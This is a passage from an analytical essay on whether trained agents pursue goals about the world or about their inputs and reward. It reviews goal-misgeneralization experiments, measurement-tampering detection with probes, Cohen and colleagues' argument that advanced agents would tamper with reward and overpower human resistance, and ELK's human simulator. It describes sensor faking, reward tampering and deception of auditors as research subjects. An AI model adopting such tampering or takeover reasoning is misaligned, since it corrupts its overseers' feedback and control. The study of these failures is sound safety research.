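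Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about what designers can bring about on purpose, though people sometimes take it to mean that training yields only shallow goals. He allows that a goal might end up being about the environment by accident, and he thinks this happened to humans, at least in part. Shard theory is about what tends to happen, so both could be right if agents often came to want apricots but their designers had no way to make sure of it.

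For Pope and Turner, people are the main evidence that learning from reward can produce goals about real things. Yudkowsky points out that people also have many goals about their own inner states. Neither reading of the human case shows how often a neural network would form each kind of goal.

Yudkowsky is right that the training data can't single out the apricot as the goal, but that is because the data fits a goal about the apricot and a goal about the pixels equally well while the causal chain between them is intact. A tendency to learn shallow goals would have to come from the network's inductive bias, and his argument doesn't show that networks have that bias.

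### Diamonds and tampered sensors

A pointer to the distal state is useful only if the network represents that state. Some evidence that networks do so comes from the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe how Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves. Later analysis found that a linear function of the model's internal activity gave the state of the board. When researchers altered this activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards outside the training distribution. In Othello, though, the list of moves determines the board, so the study can't show what a network represents when its sensor readings don't match the world.

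Roger and colleagues built four data sets in which the sensor readings differ from the state they are meant to measure. The approach draws on the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposes finding the normal reason why a network predicts that the sensors will show a diamond in a vault, then checking whether that reason still applies to a new case.

In the diamond data set, each example is a short Python program. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector has rewritten the functions behind the shine and the description, and the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond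 is gone.

Roger and colleagues trained CodeGen-350M, a small code model, to predict the readings. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs with no tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs were fakes, with three positive readings and no diamond, and the data did not label them as fakes. Roger and colleagues hoped that a network would have to compute the thing being measured before it could predict several measurements of it, which is the compression argument in another form. They acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this.

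To find out what the network had learned, they trained a probe, here a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The probe learned to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones whose readings disagreed, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. They then tested it on programs with three positive readings and scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real diamond above a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5, and so would any method that used only the readings, because they are the same in both groups.

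Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later repeated the test on two of the data sets:

| Data set | How well the network predicted single readings | Probe, Roger and colleagues | Probe, Daniels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target, which may deceive its auditor | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.961 |
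| Properties of edited texts | 0.84 | better than simple methods, but well below the ceiling | not tested |
| Programs that may pass their tests but be wrong | 0.77 | no better than simple methods | not tested |

Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones, because chance differences in the underlying networks may explain the gap. The ceiling on the diamonds is the score of a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of their methods came close to it, and in another that four did.

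Still, the first two rows are good evidence that a network trained only on readings can represent more than the readings. The probe detects tampering rather than the presence of diamonds, but a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect on the stories, so the network also contained information about the outcome.

This does not hold in the last two rows. The networks there were worse at predicting the readings, and failed tampering attempts gave the probe no strong evidence to learn from. Roger and colleagues also doubt that predicting a program's test results requires working out whether the program is correct.

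Roger and colleagues also got more direct evidence on inductive bias by training probes only on trusted examples, where the readings and the truth always agreed. If networks favored the truth, these probes should have ranked real successes above fakes. On the stories, they tended to rank fakes higher, scoring significantly below 0.5. Favoring the readings would have given a score of about 0.5, so the probes had probably picked up some other feature. It may have been writing style, since all the trusted stories were in deliberately simple English.

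Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, also starts with examples where the readings and the truth agree. They trained a network with two outputs on these examples, and trained the outputs to disagree confidently on some unlabelled examples. One output could then follow the readings while the other followed the truth. On the diamonds, ACE came within 0.01 of the probe's score without using any readings from the untrusted programs, and on the stories it did much better than the simple methods. The network could learn either answer, but it needed extra training to separate them. The researchers also built in the fact that the diamond is missing when the two answers differ.

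EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A detector without labels for the two modes distinguished them with an average AUROC of 0.95. The researchers deliberately trained the models to have both modes, so the result shows only that such a difference can be detected inside a network.

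*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) reports that models estimating temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors were about equally accurate, yet differed systematically in how they turned readings into temperatures. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that two networks have settled on the same quantity behind their sensors.

None of these networks was an agent. Roger and colleagues worked with fixed data, and they propose, as a next step, training an agent that has an incentive to tamper. Such an agent would have to understand the vault well enough to tamper successfully. Keeping track of where the real diamond was, and what each sensor would show without it, would help the agent fake one convincingly. One would therefore expect a clear internal representation of the diamond in an agent that is skilled at tampering as well as in one that honestly protects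 the diamond.

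## What goal misgeneralization experiments show

Reinforcement-learning agents, unlike classifiers, take actions that can show which goals they pursue. Researchers have trained many such agents on tasks where two goals earn the same or nearly the same reward, then changed the task so that the goals require different actions. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it stays competent after the change but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

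### The coin and the right-hand wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, contains the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, whose games generate their own levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level.

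In training, the researchers put the coin at the right-hand end of every level, next to a wall. They trained a convolutional network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and gave it only the pixels of the current frame. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped to the end of the level, and generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had a slight influence.

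The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and randomising more levels had a larger effect. At 2 percent, an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2 percent of its reward, so a little selection pressure was enough to overcome most of whatever bias the network had towards the right-hand end.

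The agent's tendency to head right rather than toward the coin may come from how CoinRun displays its levels. The game shows only part of a level at a time, so the coin is off screen for most of a training level. An agent with no memory has to head right during that time even if its goal is the coin. It therefore gets far more practice at heading right than at approaching coins.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic to help train the "actor" that chooses actions. They compared the critic's ratings of 950 images from different stages of a level. The ratings were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times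 it got there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

In PPO, the critic affects the actor only during training, and in CoinRun the two ended up with different goals. This weakens the case that availability shapes an agent's goals through its critic.

### Cheese, keys and chests

In another game from the suite, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and made the region larger with each run. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Since the cheese was usually not in the exact corner in those runs, the preference for the corner survived some selection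 pressure.

In a variant of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, so location was not a clue. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It had apparently learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

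In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

Opening a chest triggers the reward, and picking up a key comes one step earlier. An agent that pursues keys has therefore learned a goal farther from the reward than the intended one. This is probably because keys were scarce in training and the agent encountered them more often than it opened chests, an explanation that doesn't depend on how close either goal is to the reward.

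A side observation from the same game is more relevant to the question. The top right corner of the screen shows icons for the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those icons instead of opening the remaining chests. Like the photograph of an apricot, the icons look like the real thing, but there are no keys at that spot in the maze. The behaviour fits an input-side goal, but it also fits an agent that wanted real keys and mistook the icons for them. Nobody tested whether this agent could tell the difference.

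Any such reading of behaviour needs a way to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed rules d that map observations to actions

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula. The researchers checked this definition on simulated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent, versus 7 percent for a path that wandered at random after the starting point moved.

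The formula can identify a goal only if it is on the list of possible goals. In this check, the list contained only squares in the grid. If an agent had been pursuing a pattern in its input, the formula would still have identified the best-fitting square as its goal.

### Monsters, trees and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues added examples in which the agent's own actions change its situation. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

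One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it didn't ignore apples. Its behaviour fell between "shields always" and "shields while there are monsters", so a set of weights describes its goal better than either phrase. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did experience periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

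The agent in Tree Gridworld trained in a single endless episode. While it was clumsy, any improvement in chopping trees brought more reward, so "chop fast" and "chop sustainably" were equally good goals. Their rewards diverged once the agent became skilled. It cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, it drove them extinct.

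Another of their examples is relevant to the feedback branch because the agent could observe its own past reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

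The agent did not abandon the partner after a few penalties, though an agent that competently pursued its observed reward should have. That is some evidence against a strong bias towards feedback in the input, but training heavily favoured the partner. The partner had never been wrong, and an additional training task required the network to predict the partner's position, which must have made the partner very easy to identify. The agent may also never have learned to interpret a run of penalties, in which case its failure is little evidence about its goal.

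Shah and colleagues found the spheres example in an existing system, but they designed many of their other examples to produce misgeneralization. They point out that such examples provide little information about how often it happens.

### Training on one object, then another

In a more systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained 298 agents in small mazes, each with a black, red or blue goal object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second object for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distracting object that gave no reward.

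Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on as a goal. They ran 100 mazes for each pair and counted which object the agent reached first. They used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, much as chess players are rated from their games. These scores predicted the agent's preference in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, so what each agent pursued was fairly stable, at least in these mazes.

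Shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation.

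To predict these preferences from an agent's training, they developed a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, w. An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. A matrix S links the hidden numbers to the features, and the object's value is

V = φ · Sw

In a maze with only that object, the chance that the agent reaches it before time runs out is eⱽ/(1 + eⱽ). To simulate training, Brown and Young repeatedly adjust w in the direction that most increases this chance, plus a bonus for randomness of strength τ. The bonus keeps the value from growing for ever, and the adjustments stop when the goal object's value reaches 1/τ. If all values start at zero, training on goal g gives another object o the value

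V(o) = (1/τ) · (φ_o · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

The matrix SSᵀ describes how much training on one feature carries over to another. Its diagonal entries act as each feature's learning speed. Fitting them to the agents' choices gave 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 each for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black.

Putting the fitted numbers into the formula, with starting values of zero and training continued until the values settle, gives these results:

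| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent gives a red cross a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Training on the red cross stops when that value reaches 1/τ, or 1.43, so the second stage adds only 0.83, and some of that goes to red. The agent ends up valuing crosses about a third as much as an agent trained on the red cross alone. The value it gives diamonds hardly changes. It would choose the red diamond over the red cross slightly more often than not, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross.

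The model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely. No model that adds up separate values for features could have got below 0.125 on these data. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse, at 0.204, so an agent's earlier history clearly matters. Ignoring only the order of the stages raised the error to just 0.153, which suggests that order adds little on average.

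This fits the idea that an agent in the apricot kitchen would keep the first goal that works. But Brown and Young studied one small convolutional network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in other systems.

### Why the two maze studies disagree about colour

Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape, while the agent that chose the yellow gem favoured colour. The preference for shape is more surprising. The network receives an image as red, green and blue channels, and every colour in Brown and Young's study except black uses only one of them. Reading one channel seems easier than recognising a cross, so colour should be highly available.

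Brown and Young attribute the result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which earlier studies had found to sort objects by shape more than by colour. This explanation mostly restates the finding, and it doesn't fit easily with how some image classifiers rely on texture.

The maze design partly explains why shape beat colour on average. The walls are black, so an agent looking for a black object has to use shape to tell it from a wall, which lowers the average for colour. Red and blue had higher learning speeds than diamonds, so the advantage of shape over colour applies only to crosses, pluses and rings.

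The way the mazes are drawn may also have made shape easier to learn. Each cell is 16 pixels wide, and the network's first filters move across the image 4 pixels at a time. A cross therefore has the same position relative to the filters in every cell, so the network could learn it almost as a template. Drawing the objects slightly off centre, by a different amount each time, would test this guess.

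Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the 2022 result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents learn to detect the goal object through one colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Agents trained identically except for the random seed could have different preferences, and some seeds produced agents that behaved very differently from the rest.

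This could explain why the agent seemed to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would detect a yellow gem but not a red line. An agent that used the red channel would detect both. Image size may also matter, because Procgen's images are 64 pixels wide, half the width of Brown and Young's, and an object drawn with only a few pixels keeps its colour but loses most of its shape.

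Chance is another possible explanation. Langosco and colleagues describe their results as consistent across several seeds, which is hard to reconcile with what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. Brown and Young used one seed for each agent, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than a comparison between two, such as the red cross and the red diamond.

An agent that uses the green channel of its image to find an object may be pursuing the object, or it may have an input-side goal, such as making the image greener. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to give the agent a way to make its image greener without getting closer to the object.

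### How many unusual levels does it take?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how the goals that agents learn change with α, the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in average reward. Training never finds a perfect policy, so the researchers assume it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't predict how likely that is.

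They then trained agents in three gridworlds based on the 2022 games. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner-cheese maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In a third maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the agent might learn to look for the dish instead, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1 percent of levels distinguished the goals, agents in the dish maze gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps, but at lower percentages even 1.5 billion steps made little difference.

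The old paper on bias in learning algorithms proposed measuring bias by shifting the evidence towards one hypothesis until the learner adopts it, and these thresholds are close to that measurement. They depend on how long training lasts and how much reward is at stake, so they can't serve as a general scale. But within one environment, they can show what strengthens a bias.

In the dish maze, for example, the agent's input is a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the position of the cheese, and six identical grids mark the position of the dish. The researchers added the extra grids to encourage agents to learn the wrong goal. With one grid per object, even ordinary training was fairly robust when very few levels distinguished the two goals. Adding more grids for the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it. The cheese and the dish are equally far from the network, so this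 effect comes from availability alone. It is also better evidence than the classifier experiments that availability can affect what an agent pursues, as well as which features it uses.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues were mainly interested in a remedy based on regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′

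An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. If an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent will train mostly on levels where running to the corner fails. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of minimising its worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of those levels, which rules out serious misgeneralization.

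One method stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and another also made edited copies. When 1 percent of levels separated the goals, agents in the corner maze learned to go for the cheese under every such method. The best combination worked in all three environments at every non-zero share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but it relied on knowing the best possible score for each level. When the editing method had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The estimate was too low because agents rarely reach a high score by chance where chests are scarce.

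The remedy also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the goals. The reward is correct if the apricot agent holds a photograph up to its camera. The agent would earn nothing and have high regret, so the adversary would supply more photographs until the agent stopped. But the reward is wrong if wax apricots fool the observer. If they were the only fruit within reach, an agent that pursued only real apricots would have high regret, and the adversary would supply more wax ones until the agent accepted them. Training on regret could therefore correct an input-side goal but strengthen a feedback-side one.

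### Where each goal lies on the chain

The table sorts the pairs of goals by position. In Brown and Young's mazes with coloured objects, neither colour nor shape was the intended goal, because the training object always had the same colour and shape.

| Experiment | Goals in competition | Position of the two goals | What agents pursued | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin or right-hand end | Both in the level | Right-hand end | The end is always in the same direction, and the coin is often off screen |
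| Cheese in a corner | Cheese or corner | Both in the maze | Corner | The corner never moves |
| Yellow line | Line shape or yellow colour | Two features of one object | Yellow, 89 percent of the time | Colour channels, image size |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests or collecting keys | Both in the maze, with keys one step farther from the reward | Keys | Keys were scarce in training |
| Monster Gridworld | Shields when needed or shields always | Both in the grid | Something in between | Training episodes were short |
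| Tree Gridworld | Chopping sustainably or chopping fast | The same trees over different periods | Fast at first, sustainably later | Reward came to favour sustainable chopping |
| Coloured spheres | Correct order or following the partner | Both in the simulated world | Following the partner | Extra training in tracking the partner |
| Coloured objects | Colour or shape | Two features of one object | Usually shape | Black matched the walls |
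| Cheese on a dish | Cheese or dish | Both in the maze | Dish, if it filled six grids | Number of grids |

None of these pairs contrasts a goal about the world with a goal about the agent's input or feedback. In CoinRun, the wall is no closer to the sensor than the coin is. The other pairs are similar, except that keys are farther from the reward than chests are.

The corner in the 2025 maze is a borderline case. The maze always fills the same grid, so the corner is always the same cell of the agent's input. No test in the study could therefore separate the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of getting the mouse's mark into that cell. Shifting the whole maze a few cells within the input would separate them.

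The same ambiguity affects the agents that learned the intended goal. In all these games, the program produces both the agent's input and the reward from the game's true state. A coin on the screen is always a coin in the level, and touching it always earns 10 points. When an agent that trained with some randomly placed coins runs to a coin in a new place, it could be pursuing the coin, the coin's pixels or the points. Training on more varied levels made agents less likely to run to the wall, but it can't have taught them to prefer the coin to its picture, because the two always appeared together.

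The feedback branch is shorter here than in the kitchen because a line of code calculates the reward. There is no observer to fool and no button within reach, so the agent can get the reward only by doing what the code checks for. Only two results give any hint about nearness. The keys on the inventory display weakly suggest an input-side goal, and the penalties from the misleading partner weakly suggest that the agent wasn't pursuing its observed reward. Both results have other explanations, and the researchers weren't looking for either effect. A direct test would have to break a link in the chain, for example by drawing a coin on the screen where the level has none.

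## The argument from predictive accuracy

In the games above, code computes the reward without error, but human evaluators make mistakes. Yudkowsky has argued that these mistakes favour goals near the end of the feedback branch, because such goals predict the evaluator's feedback better than the intended goal does.

### Pointing at a strawberry

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, on Arbital, presents the argument using the task of putting a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. One person chooses objects and places them on the pedestal. A second person watches and presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Each press labels the scene as a positive example. In the title's metaphor, the designers are trying to point at strawberries, and the second person's judgement and her button are the finger.

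The argument has three premises:

1. The labels come at the end of a causal chain, which runs from the strawberry to the pedestal, the second person's view, her judgement and the button.
2. A concept further along the chain can fit the labels better than an earlier one. "Whatever gets the button pressed" already covers strawberries, because strawberries get the button pressed. It also covers everything else that does, while "strawberry" can't account for anything that goes wrong later in the chain.
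3. The learner understands the later links well enough to use them.

If all three are true, the concept that best fits the labels is about the button. In the article's example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor her idea of a strawberry can explain that label, so a learner has to take account of banana peels on the control-room floor to predict labels like it. If she is fooled by a convincing plastic strawberry, her judgement does explain the label. A goal about the observer's belief therefore fits labels caused by errors of judgement, but only a goal about the button also fits those caused by slips.

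Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a claim about accuracy alone. But a concept that includes the observer may also take longer to describe, and a learner with a simplicity bias trades off accuracy against description length.

### What 200 wrong labels are worth

Suppose the observer in the apricot kitchen gives 10,000 labels and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Suppose also that anyone who knew her habits could predict every mistake. A learner that knows only about apricots can allow for a 2 percent error rate, but it can't tell which labels are wrong. The information it lacks, in bits per label, is the entropy of the error rate e:

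H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

H(0.02) is 0.1414 bits per label, or 1,414 bits over 10,000 labels. A learner with a perfect model of the observer doesn't need those bits. If training works like compression, as Marty and colleagues propose, it favors the concept that includes the observer only if that concept takes fewer than 1,414 extra bits to describe. If the concept takes 5,000 extra bits, training favors it only after about 35,000 labels (5,000/0.1414).

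The saving depends on the error rate:

| Error rate | Wrong labels in 10,000 | Bits saved if every error is predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 114 |
| 1% | 100 | 808 |
| 2% | 200 | 1,414 |
| 5% | 500 | 2,864 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,690 |

By this count, a special rule about banana peels would save 15 bits on a single peel. Specifying one concept among a million takes about 20 bits, so the rule would add more bits than it saved. A learner would do better to treat the scarf as noise.

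That changes if the learner already has a complete model of the control room, including that people who slip may hit buttons. It then needs no special rule, and pointing to the button takes about as many bits as pointing to the apricot, so one predictable error could be enough to favor the button. Yudkowsky has this kind of learner in mind, and his conclusion is much stronger for it than for a small network that has to learn about the observer from scratch.

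Random errors give the opposite result. If the observer's finger slips for no reason the learner could detect, knowing all about her doesn't help predict which labels are wrong. "Apricot, with 2 percent noise" then fits as well as any concept can, and using extra bits to describe the observer doesn't improve the fit.

Most real errors are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all 200 mistakes fall among the 2,000 labels the observer gives in the evening, when she is tired, but are random within that group. A model that includes this evening pattern leaves 2,000 × H(0.1) = 938 bits unexplained, 476 fewer than a model without it. "Evening labels are less reliable" is a short rule, so encoding it would probably take fewer than 476 bits.

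The evening rule also shows a gap in the argument. A learner could adopt the rule and still have a concept of real apricots, explaining the wrong labels separately by the observer's tiredness. A historian who knows that a chronicler exaggerated the size of armies can predict what he wrote without believing it. Likewise, an agent could predict every button press and still pursue apricots. Its model would contain the same apricots, observer and mistakes as that of an agent that pursued presses, and would fit the labels equally well. The two agents would differ only in which part of the model their goal referred to.

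A classifier doesn't have this freedom. Its output is its prediction of the label, so it has to copy the mistakes in the labels to fit them best. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose output is a label or an answer, and weaker for systems that act.

Designers might try to build in the historian's attitude by forbidding the learned concept to depend on the model of the observer. Arbital warns that the concept could still depend on her indirectly. The learner might treat "strawberry" as a property of objects complicated enough to include whatever would fool the observer, because that property would still fit the labels better. One suggested remedy is to cap the concept's complexity once the learner has a good grasp of it.

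### An agent that can test its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the argument to agents that can run experiments. Cohen describes the paper's thought experiment in a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box rules out evaluators' mistakes, so any remaining problem comes from how the number reaches the agent.

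The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, because nobody can write it a model of the real world. Two models fit everything it has seen so far:

- In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward is the number the camera sees.

The camera in the proximal model supplies the reward, so the model corresponds to the button in the kitchen rather than to the agent's pixels.

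The agent can test the two models against each other by holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera while the box reads 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, the proximal model predicts 1, and the agent gets 1. Every test of this kind favors the proximal model, because the reward does come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers. Arbital describes the same problem for a system that experiments to learn what its designers meant. If the system presses the button with no strawberry in sight, it still gets a positive label.

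Would an agent bother to run the test if it thought the proximal model very unlikely? Say it gives that model a probability q, and that testing costs 0.1 of reward in lost time. If the proximal model is right, the card will add 0.6 to the reward on each of the T steps that remain. The test is worthwhile when

q · 0.6 · T > 0.1

With 10,000 steps left, that includes any q above 1 in 60,000. If each extra bit of description halves a model's initial probability, the distal model would have to be about 16 bits simpler to stop the agent from testing. With ten steps left, six bits would be enough. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider myopia, or caring only about the near future, as a possible safeguard.

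The paper's full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
3. It doesn't have a large inductive bias against the proximal model.
4. Testing the two models is cheap according to both of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
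6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to run the test and learn from it. The last two are about whether it can then take control of its reward despite human resistance.

Assumption 3 bears directly on whether networks favour nearby goals. The argument would work even for agents biased against the proximal model, as long as the bias was too small to outweigh the value of the test.

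Cohen accepts that assumption 3 can fail. For an agent that has only ever played simulated chess, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much shorter model than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. But he expects agents that do economically useful work to need a model of the real world anyway, so the proximal model would add little length. He also compares dismissing the proximal model without evidence to dogmatism, which he thinks would make an agent less competent in general. That comparison seems weak to me as stated, since an agent could be open-minded about what causes its reward without caring about reward at all.

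In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) agree that agents that maximise reward will often have a reason to tamper with it, but argue that better designs can remove that reason. An agent can tamper by rewriting the function that calculates its reward, or by feeding that function false information, as the card does. For the first kind of tampering, they propose an agent that rates future outcomes with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function. They propose other designs for the second kind. Cohen objects that those designs work only if the agent starts with a correct model of its environment, which nobody can supply for the real world.

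Both sides of this dispute assume that the agent maximises reward. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal. They identify which actions would raise the reward, but leave open whether training a network with reward produces an agent that looks for those actions.

### Translating or simulating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same choice for a system that answers questions. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. The designers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

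Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers "yes". In the kitchen example, the direct translator corresponds to the goal about the apricot, and the human simulator to the goal about the observer's belief.

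If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it copies the mistake. If they never do, both reporters fit perfectly, and inductive bias decides between them. Christiano and colleagues name Yudkowsky among those who see labelling errors as the main obstacle, but they think inductive bias is the more fundamental one. They suggest several ways to reduce the harm from errors:

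- penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better
- train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong
- find the few examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulating people, then recheck them or throw them out

They also expect that if training favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it should still do so when a small enough number are wrong. By their rule of thumb, a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The entropy calculation suggests that the tolerable number of errors also depends on how strong the bias is. A 100-bit bias towards the direct translator would outweigh eight predictable errors in 10,000 labels, which are worth 94 bits, but not nine, which are worth 104.

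An inductive bias toward simplicity would favour the direct translator over the human simulator if the predictor's reasoning resembles human reasoning. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary can grow as the predictor becomes more complex, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

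Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People recognise large objects by how the counts change, without knowing which cells make them up. A direct translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. A human simulator only has to encode how the objects behave, which takes fewer bits once the objects are large enough.

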